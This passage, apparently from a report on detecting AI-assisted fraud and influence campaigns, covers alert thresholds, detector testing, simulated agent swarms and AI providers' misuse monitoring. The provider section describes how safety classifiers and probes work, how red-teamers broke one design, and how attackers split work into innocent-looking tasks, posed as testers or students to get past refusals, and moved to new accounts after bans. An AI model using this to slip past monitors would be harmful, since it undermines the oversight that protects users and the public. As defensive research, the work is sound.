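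The results largely support Schroeder and colleagues. Detectors of identical text, shared links and synchronized posting failed once a campaign reworded its posts, dropped the links or staggered its timing. The detector that looked for similar meaning found loud campaigns, including those that published half in Russian and half in English, but missed quiet ones, where each channel pushed the story only once a day. Its false alarms also fell unevenly on channels with different political views, which is a serious problem for a platform that says it ignores what people post.

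These detectors used only public posts. Telegram would also have login, device and registration records, but the campaigns in the experiment had none. The experiment is therefore a good test of what outside researchers can find, and it probably underestimates what a platform could find using all its records.

### Agents that nobody told to hide

Orlando and colleagues simulated a social network of 50 accounts, all run by language models. They told ten of the accounts to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but not how to coordinate. The similarity score for re-shared posts averaged 0.28 to 0.35 among the ten, depending on how much they knew about each other, and 0.11 among the rest. The ten accounts' posts were also more similar in meaning, scoring about 0.9 against 0.62 for the rest.

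AI also ran the honest accounts, so AI use can't explain the gap. The shared goal produced the gap, and the agents widened it by repeating whatever had worked for their teammates. Telling the ten who their teammates were was enough to raise the proportion of their re-shares that went to each other from 82 to 96 per cent.

This is encouraging for detection, but nobody told the agents to avoid being caught, and an operator who had read about these measures would surely tell them to. The figures also come from a network where one account in five was fake, and they are averages for two groups that the researchers already knew, whereas a platform has to find the group first.

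Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors in simulated networks, but a detector's score there can depend more on how varied the simulated public is than on how well the attackers hide. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram, in which language models ran the ordinary channels. Every detector failed there because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the campaigns blended in.

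### Looking for AI text instead

Platforms may not be able to rely on writing to detect swarms that hide their coordination. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer examined a network of more than a thousand Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The AI-text classifiers of the time could not tell these accounts from human ones, but the accounts' links to one another did give them away. Yang and Menczer found the network because some accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's stock refusals, which call it an AI language model, so their search would have missed more careful operators.

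In the newer Telegram work, a simple classifier based on short runs of characters did much better. It separated the simulated posts from real ones by the same channels with an AUROC of 0.96, in both English and Russian. Part of that score may come from differences in subject matter, since the same method also separated real posts from older real posts with an AUROC of 0.66. The conditions were also favourable, because the classifier was trained on posts from the one model that wrote all the fakes, and nobody had tried to disguise them.

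Even a perfect classifier for AI-written text would flag many honest people who post with a chatbot's help, the same weakness it has against email fraud. A style classifier could still be useful after a platform has found a cluster of accounts, since thirty supposedly unrelated people whose posts share one model's style are more suspicious than one person whose posts do.

### What a swarm would find hard to hide

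Operators of a swarm must register, buy or steal accounts. AI can write a persona's biography but can't give a new account a real past, which is why someone stockpiled 575,000 accounts. Old accounts bought from the same seller may still be linked by shared devices, registration patterns or earlier owners. Operators can rent internet addresses and use fresh devices to make their accounts look unrelated, as the Iranian network in Africa did, but this costs money for every persona, and Meta found that network anyway.

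Staying active for a long time helps a swarm of fake accounts persuade people, but it also makes the swarm easier to detect. Suppose two accounts in a quiet swarm make the same point on three days in ten, while unrelated honest accounts do so on one day in ten. A week is too short to reveal the difference. After 60 days, the swarm's pair will have matched about 18 times, against 6 for an honest pair, and only about one honest pair in 70,000 would reach 18 by chance. A detector that looks at only six hours of activity can't collect this evidence, so platforms would have to compare accounts over months. But two sincere supporters of the same party might match just as often, and a longer window can't separate them from the swarm.

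A swarm's shared aim is the hardest trace to remove. Its accounts have to favour the same candidate, attack the same person or send people to the same website, or the operator gains nothing from running them together. They can do so less often, as in the quiet Telegram campaigns, where ten channels published ten story posts a day instead of forty. An operator can make up the loss with more accounts, but then has to obtain those and keep them separate too.

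Even a swarm that closely copied a genuine movement would consist of fake accounts, so a platform could ask the accounts in a suspicious cluster to prove that real people run them, much as a clerk phones a supplier before changing its bank details. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger proof of identity but warn that millions of people online have no identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents need anonymity to speak safely. Asking only the flagged accounts would spare most users, but genuine protesters would also be asked if their movement looked coordinated.

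## Setting the alarm threshold and testing it on both kinds of attack

Most of the detectors described so far give each event a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Phoning a supplier or asking an account holder for proof of identity takes minutes, so a defender can do it for a few dozen events a day but not for thousands.

### A million emails and 20 attacks

Take a mail service that receives a million emails a day, 20 of them attacks, and a detector with a recall of 95 per cent. On an average day it catches 19 attacks. Its precision then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

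| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 79% |

A rate of 0.1 per cent sounds strict, yet 98 of every 100 alarms are false.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same base rate for an imaginary small network. Each day the network produced a million log records and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector had a recall of 70 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 58 per cent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that false-positive rate and still catch more than half of the intrusions. That now looks too pessimistic for some narrow jobs, since Barracuda reports that BEC-Guard raises one false alarm per 5.3 million emails.

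Axelsson also grouped the ten records of an intrusion into one event, which left 100,000 events a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent then produces 100 false alarms instead of 1,000. Precision is still about 2 per cent, but analysts have a tenth as many alarms to check. A mail service gets the same benefit by grouping forty near-identical invoices into one alert.

Keeping recall at 95 per cent in every row of the table is optimistic. Raising a real detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more attacks, so the results in the last row require a much better detector than those in the first.

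### Starting from the analysts' time

A team can set the threshold based on the hours its analysts have. According to *SherAgent* (2026), an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, two analysts who each spend six hours a day on alerts can handle about 48 a day. If 19 of those are real attacks, 29 can be false, which allows a false-positive rate of about 1 in 34,000.

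The team can find the matching threshold without labelling any mail. As Hopper does with logins, it scores the last 30 days of email, 30 million messages, and takes the 1,440th highest score (48 alerts a day × 30 days). The team then runs known attacks through the detector and counts how many score above the threshold. If only 12 of 20 do, recall is 60 per cent, and the team needs a better detector or more staff. Attacks and false alarms both come in bursts, so it is sensible to aim for 40 alerts a day and keep some time spare.

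Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, suggest doing without a fixed threshold. Analysts start with the highest score and work down until their time runs out. The workload therefore matches the time they have, on quiet and busy days alike. But an attack at two in the morning would wait in the queue, so a team probably still needs a very high threshold for waking somebody up.

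In purely financial terms, a far larger budget could make sense. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, analysts would investigate about 54 alerts for each attack they caught. If each alert took $20 of their time, catching an attack would cost about $1,070, while the average reported loss from business email compromise is $123,000. The checks would save more than they cost even if only one attack in 100 would otherwise have succeeded. But they would take about 255 hours of work a day, and people may not stay attentive through hundreds of false alarms.

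### How analysts cope with false alarms

Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore alarms if precision was low, even when there were few enough alarms to investigate. The evidence for this is mixed.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people, mostly students, each judged 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86 per cent were false for the other. The second group took about 40 per cent longer. On average, 42 per cent of the alarms it passed on for investigation were real, compared with 80 per cent for the first group.

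Most of that drop occurred because real attacks made up a smaller share of the second set of alarms. Somebody who passed on 78 per cent of real alarms and 20 per cent of false ones, as the first group did on average, would have a precision of 80 per cent on the first set and 39 per cent on the second. The second group also caught fewer of the real attacks, 69 per cent compared with 78, but chance could explain the difference. Each person in that group saw only seven real attacks in a session of under an hour, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of months of false alarms. The paper cites an earlier study in which people did miss more malicious emails when 99 per cent of the mail was harmless.

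Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners for *99% False Positives*, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems raise an overwhelming number of alerts. In interviews, 21 practitioners attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", where the rule correctly detects real activity that has a legitimate reason. For example, a supplier may really have changed banks. The paper also describes the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool spotted the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. However, the paper notes that an earlier study found false positives were not a major problem for analysts.

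Analysts also quieten a noisy rule by adding exclusions, for example to make it ignore a backup program. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87 per cent of exclusions were still in force three years later. An attacker with no special privileges could meet 64 per cent of the exclusions that name a file path just by choosing the right file name. A company's private rules may have a different history, but the incentives are similar, because people add exclusions to stop noise and nobody is responsible for removing them later.

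### Adding up weak signals

Raising precision without losing recall usually means combining signals. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each signal, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

**log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + …**

Each signal is then worth a fixed number of points. The logarithms are base 10, so each point multiplies the odds by ten. The figures here are invented.

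| Signal | Frauds that show it | Harmless emails that show it | Likelihood ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for payment into an account the firm has never paid | 50% | 0.05% | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Sender's domain is under a month old | 30% | 0.3% | 100 | 2.0 |
| Replies go to a different address | 40% | 2% | 20 | 1.3 |

Prior odds of 20 per million correspond to a score of −4.7 points. An email with all three signals scores −4.7 + 6.3 = 1.6, so the odds are about 40 to 1 that it is a fraud. With the strongest signal alone, the odds would be 1 to 50.

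The sum is correct only if the signals are independent within frauds and within harmless mail. Suppose the firm adds a fourth signal, "nobody here has received mail from this domain before", which appears in 60 per cent of frauds and 3 per cent of harmless emails. Its ratio is 20, which adds 1.3 points. But almost every domain under a month old is also new to the firm, so the fourth signal adds almost no information once the detector has counted the domain's age. Because the detector counts the same fact twice, it gives an email with only those two signals odds of 1 to 25, when the true odds are about 1 to 500. It will make this error for every honest new business that writes to the firm.

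The simplest fix is to treat overlapping signals as one and measure how often the combination occurs in frauds and in harmless mail. With enough labelled examples, a logistic regression can account for overlap among many signals at once, because it fits all the weights together and gives less weight to a signal that repeats another. If neither is possible, the total can still be used to rank messages, though not as a probability, and the alert budget then sets the threshold.

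Overlap between signals also matters when attackers start using AI. If a detector adds points for misspellings, odd grammar and a reused template, an attacker can remove all three signals with one chatbot prompt, so they are not independent safeguards.

Uetz and colleagues tested a simple way of combining scores on eight collections of alerts. They scored each alert on its severity, the number of other alerts nearby, the number of different kinds of alert nearby, its rarity, and whether it recurred at regular intervals. A weighted average of the five scores had a mean AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best single score, the variety of alerts within an hour, and 0.72 for severity alone. Rarity and irregular timing by themselves did no better than chance at identifying attacks.

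In one collection of 9,186 alerts, the top tenth contained 43 of the 44 real ones, compared with about 29 if the alerts had been sorted by severity. Analysts would still have had to read about 920 alerts to find those 43. Averaging the logarithms of the scores, which is closer to the sum above, gave almost the same AUROC (0.91). But one attack step often set off several rules at once, so these scores overlap too, and multiplying them would not have given accurate odds.

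### Measuring the recall gap

To find out whether a detector is AI-agnostic, a tester fixes a list of attack goals, such as getting the clerk to pay $48,200 into a new account, and has people produce attacks for each goal with and without AI. The tester sets the threshold once, using harmless mail, and applies it to both groups of attacks. The *recall gap* is the difference in recall between the two groups.

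The comparison needs to use the threshold the firm will run, because detectors with similar AUROCs can perform differently at that threshold. In one experiment by Arp and colleagues, two programs for finding security flaws in code had AUROCs of 0.984 and 0.986, but at a false-positive rate of 2.9 per cent, one found 82 per cent of the flaws and the other found 96 per cent.

Suppose the detector catches 180 of 200 attacks made without AI (90 per cent) and 160 of 200 made with it (80 per cent). The gap is 10 points, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 3.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 17 points. The detector almost certainly does worse against AI-assisted attacks, but the drop in its detection rate could be minor or serious.

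A small measured gap is even harder to interpret. If the figures were 90 and 87 per cent, the interval would run from about −3 to 9 points, so the tester couldn't tell whether AI matters. A tester should decide in advance how large a gap the firm can accept, say five points, and call the detector AI-agnostic only if the whole interval lies within that limit. Narrowing the first interval to two points either side would take about 2,400 attacks in each group.

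Pairing gets more out of the same 200 goals. Each goal has one version made without AI and one made with it, and everything the test isn't about stays the same, including the sending account, the link and the destination of the money. The totals could then break down like this:

| | AI version caught | AI version missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Human version caught** | 155 | 25 |
| **Human version missed** | 5 | 15 |

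The 170 pairs with matching results don't show which version is harder to catch. If AI made no difference, the other 30 would split about evenly, like coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tries. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Chen and colleagues used to compare detectors' results on different rewrites of the same phishing messages. The gap is still 10 points, but the interval narrows to about 5 to 15 because pairing removes the noise caused by some goals being harder than others.

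The AI versions should come from several models and prompting methods, since Chen and colleagues found that changing only the model could drastically change a detector's recall. The human versions should also be new, because old phishing collections differ from new AI text in ways other than who wrote them.

A paired test of wording misses differences in how attackers run their campaigns, because it forces the AI-assisted attacker to behave like the other one. The estate agents Proofpoint described received more than 30 different approaches from different accounts, and AI makes that sort of campaign easier to run. A second test should therefore give two teams the same goal and the same number of hours, let only one of them use AI, and let each choose its own methods. The tester then compares how many of each team's campaigns the detector catches. This comparison may show a large gap even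 if the detector did equally well on both attackers in the wording test.

### Testing harmless mail that AI wrote

A detector could pass the recall test by treating AI writing as suspicious. It would then catch AI-assisted attacks at least as often as others, but it would also wrongly flag more emails from honest people who use chatbots. A negative gap, meaning higher recall on AI-assisted attacks than on others, is therefore also a warning. Testers can check for this problem by having a chatbot tidy real harmless emails and comparing how often the detector flags the original and tidied versions.

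At a false-positive rate of 1 in 200,000, a few thousand emails would probably produce no false alarms in either their original or AI-tidied versions, so the tester can temporarily lower the threshold until the detector flags, say, 1 per cent of the originals. If it flags 100 of 10,000 originals and 300 of the tidied versions, emails from honest AI users are three times as likely to be flagged. The ratio may differ at the stricter threshold, but a threefold difference is enough reason to examine what the detector has learned. If that ratio held and AI helped with a fifth of harmless mail, those emails would cause about 43 per cent of the false alarms.

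The harmless set also needs emails that resemble attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) notes that false positives in live systems mostly come from legitimate work that looks like an attack. Its test data for computer networks therefore include emergency repairs, nightly backups and new software, each with its own label, so the tester can trace every false alarm to a cause. For email, the equivalents are messages from suppliers who have changed banks, chief executives using a personal address, and new customers in a hurry.

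### How tests mislead

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning in security from the field's four leading conferences. Every paper made at least three of ten common mistakes. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still advises researchers to read the list of mistakes before designing an experiment.

Researchers can mistakenly train a detector on data from later than the attacks it is tested on. If they shuffle several years of email and split it at random, emails from the same campaign land in both halves, so the detector is tested on attacks like those it trained on. Arp and colleagues found leaks of this general kind, at least in part, in 73 per cent of the papers they reviewed. A drop in recall when the data is split by date instead is a sign of such a leak. For AI-assisted attacks, the test half should also include text from models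 released after the training period.

Uetz and colleagues got their best scores by using alerts from both before and after the one being judged, which a team can do if it is willing to wait. With only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely better than sorting by severity.

Simulated attacks can be much too easy to detect. Arp and colleagues examined a recording of one that flooded a network of three computers and nine household devices with traffic. Normal activity seemed to stop when the attack began. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6 per cent of the malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, while an elaborate neural detector caught 88.2 per cent. A test that such a simple rule can pass is too easy to justify a more complicated detector. Invented phishing messages need the same check. If counting exclamation marks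 is enough to separate them from harmless mail, the test is poor evidence of how well a detector would catch real fraud.

Test sets also tend to contain far too many attacks. With 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless emails, the detector from the start of this section would catch 950 attacks and raise one false alarm at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Its precision would be 99.9 per cent in the test but 2 per cent on real mail. Testers can avoid this mistake, which becomes obvious in the first week of use, by recalculating precision for the real base rate. Attacks made up between 1 and 98 per cent of the alerts in Uetz and colleagues' eight collections, but 0.01 per cent in one operations centre that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite. A test also needs enough harmless mail. To support a claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 200,000, it would need about 600,000 harmless emails with no false alarms.

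The "normal" data may contain undetected attacks. An anomaly detector trained on a month when an intruder was active will learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal. In the test, an unnoticed attack counts as a correct pass if the detector misses it and as a false alarm if it flags it. Arp and colleagues advise checking labels by hand, either for the false positives or for a random sample. With 20 attacks per million emails, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none, so reviewers will learn more from the supposed false alarms and the emails that scored just below the threshold. If they find real attacks there, the test's recall and false-positive rate were both wrong.

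Testing only on stored attacks misses how attackers adapt to the detector. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an opponent who knows the system and looks for its weak points, which more than half of the papers they reviewed failed to do, at least in part. AI makes repeated attempts easier. If each reworded email had an independent 90 per cent chance of being caught, an attacker who sent ten would get at least one through about 65 per cent of the time. A useful test therefore lets a team see the detector's verdicts, rewrite the attack with AI and try again, measuring recall after one, five and twenty attempts. If recall is high after one attempt but much lower by the fifth, that suggests the detector relies on wording. Blocking the sender after the first alarm would also help, so the test should include it if the real system does.

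### After deployment

A detector that passes every test can still perform worse later, because attackers, honest users and AI models keep changing. Arp and colleagues call one form of this *label shift*, a change in the proportion of attacks. In the example with five false alarms a day, halving the number of attacks would lower precision from 79 to 66 per cent, even if the detector stayed the same.

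| What to watch | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Alerts per day | Honest mail has changed, perhaps because of new invoicing software, or a campaign has begun |
| Share of investigated alerts that are real | Attacks have become rarer or commoner, or more honest activity looks like an attack |
| Attacks that staff, suppliers or banks report first | Recall may be falling |
| Recall on planted attacks, with and without AI | A recall gap is opening |
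| False alarms on mail that AI helped to write | The detector has begun to treat AI style as evidence |

Recall is the hardest measure to monitor because nobody can count the attacks that everyone missed, but attacks reported by other sources give an estimate. If staff and banks report 30 attacks in three months and the detector had already flagged 24 of them, its recall on those is 80 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure could be between about 63 and 90 per cent. It is probably towards the lower end, because people tend to notice clumsy attacks, which the detector is also more likely to catch.

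Planted attacks give a cleaner measure of recall. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks to measure how well a security operations centre performs, which tests the analysts as well as the detector. If half of the planted attacks come from people working without AI and half from people using the newest models, the recall-gap test can continue after launch. The planted attacks need to be replaced regularly, or the detector will learn to recognise them.

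Retraining changes the scale of the scores, so the old threshold may produce five alerts a day or five hundred. The team has to derive the threshold again from recent mail after each retraining. Exclusions need review on the same schedule, starting with broad ones that an attacker could match by choosing a file name or sender name.

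## Monitoring misuse at AI providers

Companies that run AI models for customers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, can sometimes see an attack being prepared, whereas a mail service sees it when it arrives. Every request to these providers involves AI, so an AI label has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and doesn't help distinguish attacks from legitimate use. Providers only need to determine whether a request is part of an attack.

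The fraudster in the timber case and an honest supplier's bookkeeper may use the same words to ask a chatbot for a note about new bank details. But the fraudster may have used one account to request forty such notes in the names of forty suppliers, and may have paid for that account with a card previously used on a banned one.

A provider can check single requests with a *content classifier*, a model that evaluates only what a request or reply contains. It can also use *account-level monitoring*, which assesses a user, or a group of linked users, by activity over time. A classifier can stop a harmful reply before the customer has finished reading it. Account-level monitoring usually takes longer, but it can detect misuse that is visible only across several requests.

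### Classifiers for requests and replies

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for the classifiers it uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an input classifier checked each request, and an output classifier checked the reply as the model wrote it and could cut the reply off midway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and generate new examples.

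This protection was expensive. As Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) recount in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first version refused 0.38 per cent of live traffic and added 23 per cent to the computing bill. Their successor reads each reply together with the request that led to it, because a reply can look harmless alone. It works in three steps:

1. A *linear probe* checks every exchange. While a model processes text, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm.
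2. If the score passes a threshold, which happens in about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, a separate classifier reads the exchange. This classifier is itself a small language model.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses to continue if the result is too high.

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Many false alarms from the probe are also acceptable, since each one leads only to a second check. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The scores of two separate classifiers were more alike, so adding the second helped less.

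Paid testers tried to break four designs. A "serious breach" was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
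| One classifier for request and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A cheap classifier, then a costlier one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| The probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The computing savings are large and convincing. The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the team's own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

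The evidence on breaches is weaker. At the older design's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 breaches, and testers would have found one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Still, nobody got full answers to all eight questions in 1,736 hours of testing on the final design, which is reassuring. But expert testers outside the paid programme did get full answers to all eight from the third design, using a lot of effort and automated tools.

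Some refused requests may be real misuse, so a refusal rate isn't quite a false-positive rate. But most refusals probably affect people who mean no harm, because would-be weapon makers are so rare. At ten million exchanges a day, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means 5,000 refusals. Scientists are likely to be refused disproportionately often, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

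Other companies have built similar systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first runs a quick classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and uses one that needs more computing power only if necessary. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for detecting cyberattacks, trained at the company Reflection AI on more than a million labelled pieces of AI agents' work. The probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7 per cent for a language model that read only the text. In a test with 64 simultaneous users, it slowed the main model's output by 0.6 per cent, though it ran on an extra processor.

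Both cyber monitors were set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions. That rate is tolerable for a first stage that passes flagged sessions on for further checks, but a provider that blocked that many harmless sessions would soon lose customers.

### What Meta's cyber classifier flags

Weapons classifiers have a fairly clear target because few people need detailed instructions for making nerve gas, but classifiers for hacking have a less clear one. Meta analysed about a month of requests flagged by the cyber classifier on its Meta AI chatbot. The analysis used overlapping categories, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

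| What the flagged request involved | Share of flagged requests |
|---|---|
| Developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) | Nearly 92% |
| A program for controlling someone else's computer remotely | About 15% |
| Code that makes a computer connect back to an attacker | About 15% |
| Ransomware | 1.3% |
| Avoiding detection | 1% |

Meta concludes that most of the people behind these requests were at an early stage, still building their tools. That may be right, but security staff also write exploits to check whether a flaw is real and whether a repair has worked, and students write them for coursework and competitions. Meta acknowledges the overlap and allows educational and defensive uses. It doesn't estimate how many of the flagged requests came from attackers, so we can't tell from the 92 per cent whether asking for an exploit is good evidence of bad intent. To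 find out, Meta would have to know how often honest security workers make the same request.

Fewer than 5 per cent of flagged requests were for help deceiving people, although deception is a very common way into a victim's network. Meta finds this surprising, but one likely reason is that a request for a persuasive email looks like ordinary office work. The timber fraudster's request contains no malicious code, so a cyber classifier is unlikely to flag it.

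The way Meta counted may also explain the low figure for avoiding detection. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and 84.4 per cent of them had used the model to avoid defences. Meta counted requests, while Guru and colleagues counted accounts over time. If 1 in 100 flagged requests concerns avoiding detection, an account that sends 100 flagged requests has about a 63 per cent chance of sending at least one that does. The two groups also differ in other ways, since Guru and colleagues chose banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, but counting requests can still make a behaviour look rare when most accounts engage in it.

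### Judging the whole account

Harmful work can be split into requests that each look harmless. *Magnet* (2026) concludes that checking each session separately will miss such work, and that a provider should track what a user has got the model to produce over time. The monitor has to remember each session in some detail, because reducing a session to a single measure can lose the relevant signal.

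Guru and colleagues describe one way to build such a memory. For each account, they summarized the user's activity and matched the summary against the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on three things: the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The three parts are added instead of multiplied. Multiplication would give zero to a user who had built working malware with clear intent but had no known victim, and a provider needs to see such cases.

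The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16, and some low-risk ones used more than 30. The Chinese state-sponsored group whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30 and scored the maximum of 100, because its AI agents linked the techniques into whole intrusions with little human help. Moving between machines inside a victim's network was a better marker of risk. Only 54 accounts used the model for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

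These results help rank attackers, but they can't show how to tell attackers from everyone else, because every account in the study was already banned. A company hired to test a client's defences also moves between the client's machines, and it may use the same agent to do so.

Behaviour after a refusal can help to separate attackers from legitimate users. Meta allows security research but may act against people who make especially persistent attempts to get forbidden help. In a recent case, users tried several ways around a refusal in a single session, and some posed as competitors in a school hacking contest. An honest student may rephrase a request once or twice but is less likely to keep trying for hours.

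Monitoring every account threatens users' privacy. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, reduces this problem by having a language model read the conversations first and write a short description of each without personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and the model gives each group a title and summary. Clio drops groups with too few users, so that a summary can't identify one person. In one case, Anthropic found automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, though no single conversation broke the rules. Staff can act on such a group only if they can trace it to accounts, which reduces the privacy protection.

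Providers can also look for links between accounts, as social media platforms do. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Distillation* means training one model on the output of another. Developers commonly do this with their own models, but Anthropic doesn't permit it in this case and doesn't sell Claude in China.

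The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which is modest for business use. One typical prompt just asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek, one of the developers, also shared payment methods and sent their requests in coordinated patterns.

Repetition alone is weak evidence of misuse, because an honest firm that uses a model to sort invoices may send the same template a million times. But such a firm has no reason to spread the work over hundreds of accounts made to look unrelated. Resellers that mix legitimate and abusive traffic are harder to judge. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

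### What raised the alarm, and how late

Providers' threat reports show which signals worked in practice, though only for operations that somebody caught.

| Case | What first raised suspicion | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (Anthropic, 2025) | Activity that went on and on | After a handful of successful break-ins |
| MiniMax's distillation (Anthropic, 2026) | Volume, repetition and narrow focus of the prompts | While it was running, before MiniMax released the model it was training |
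| Risky virus research (Anthropic, 2026) | A classifier blocked a request, and the research was to take place at a military institute | Before Claude answered, but after the platform behind the request had gained dozens of users |
| False Israeli think tank (OpenAI, 2026) | AI-generated social media posts | About 18 months after the operators registered its website |

In the espionage campaign, the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the attackers' software divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of the "sustained nature of the attack", then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders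 can't tell how long the attackers went unnoticed.

The logs also recorded several requests a second at the group's peak, and far more data going into Claude than coming out, because Claude was sorting stolen files. A legitimate security firm's agents might work as fast, but they would rarely target about thirty unrelated governments, banks and manufacturers at once, so the range of targets was probably a better signal than the speed. Anthropic later began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

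The MiniMax case went better because Anthropic could watch the campaign from data collection to the release of MiniMax's model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The campaign still collected more than 13 million exchanges.

Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

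OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The earliest activity dates from the first week of July 2026, and the company published its account on 30 September. OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people at the Chinese company Moonshot without providing hard evidence, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes.

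Anthropic says that Google has also published a report on distillation this year. US security agencies have since named Google's Gemini as a target, along with Claude, GPT and Grok. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's first detailed disclosure. The AI companies all have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so their claims about who did it and how much harm it causes deserve some caution. Their counts of accounts and exchanges come from their own logs and are probably more reliable.

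Influence operations leave clues that only a provider can see. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated posts led to a fake "expert community" that claimed to be Israeli. The AI-written material was a useful starting point, but the operators' efforts to hide their origin and the copied academic work on their website were better evidence of deception. Bitdefender adds that the operators had told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues pointing to Russia. OpenAI can see that instruction, unlike someone who receives the finished post, but many honest people who write in a second language ask for something very similar.

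In October 2026, OpenAI reported another Russian operation, this time in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it for campaign material, so a classifier trained to recognise propaganda would have found little to flag, even though the reports described the operation when read together.

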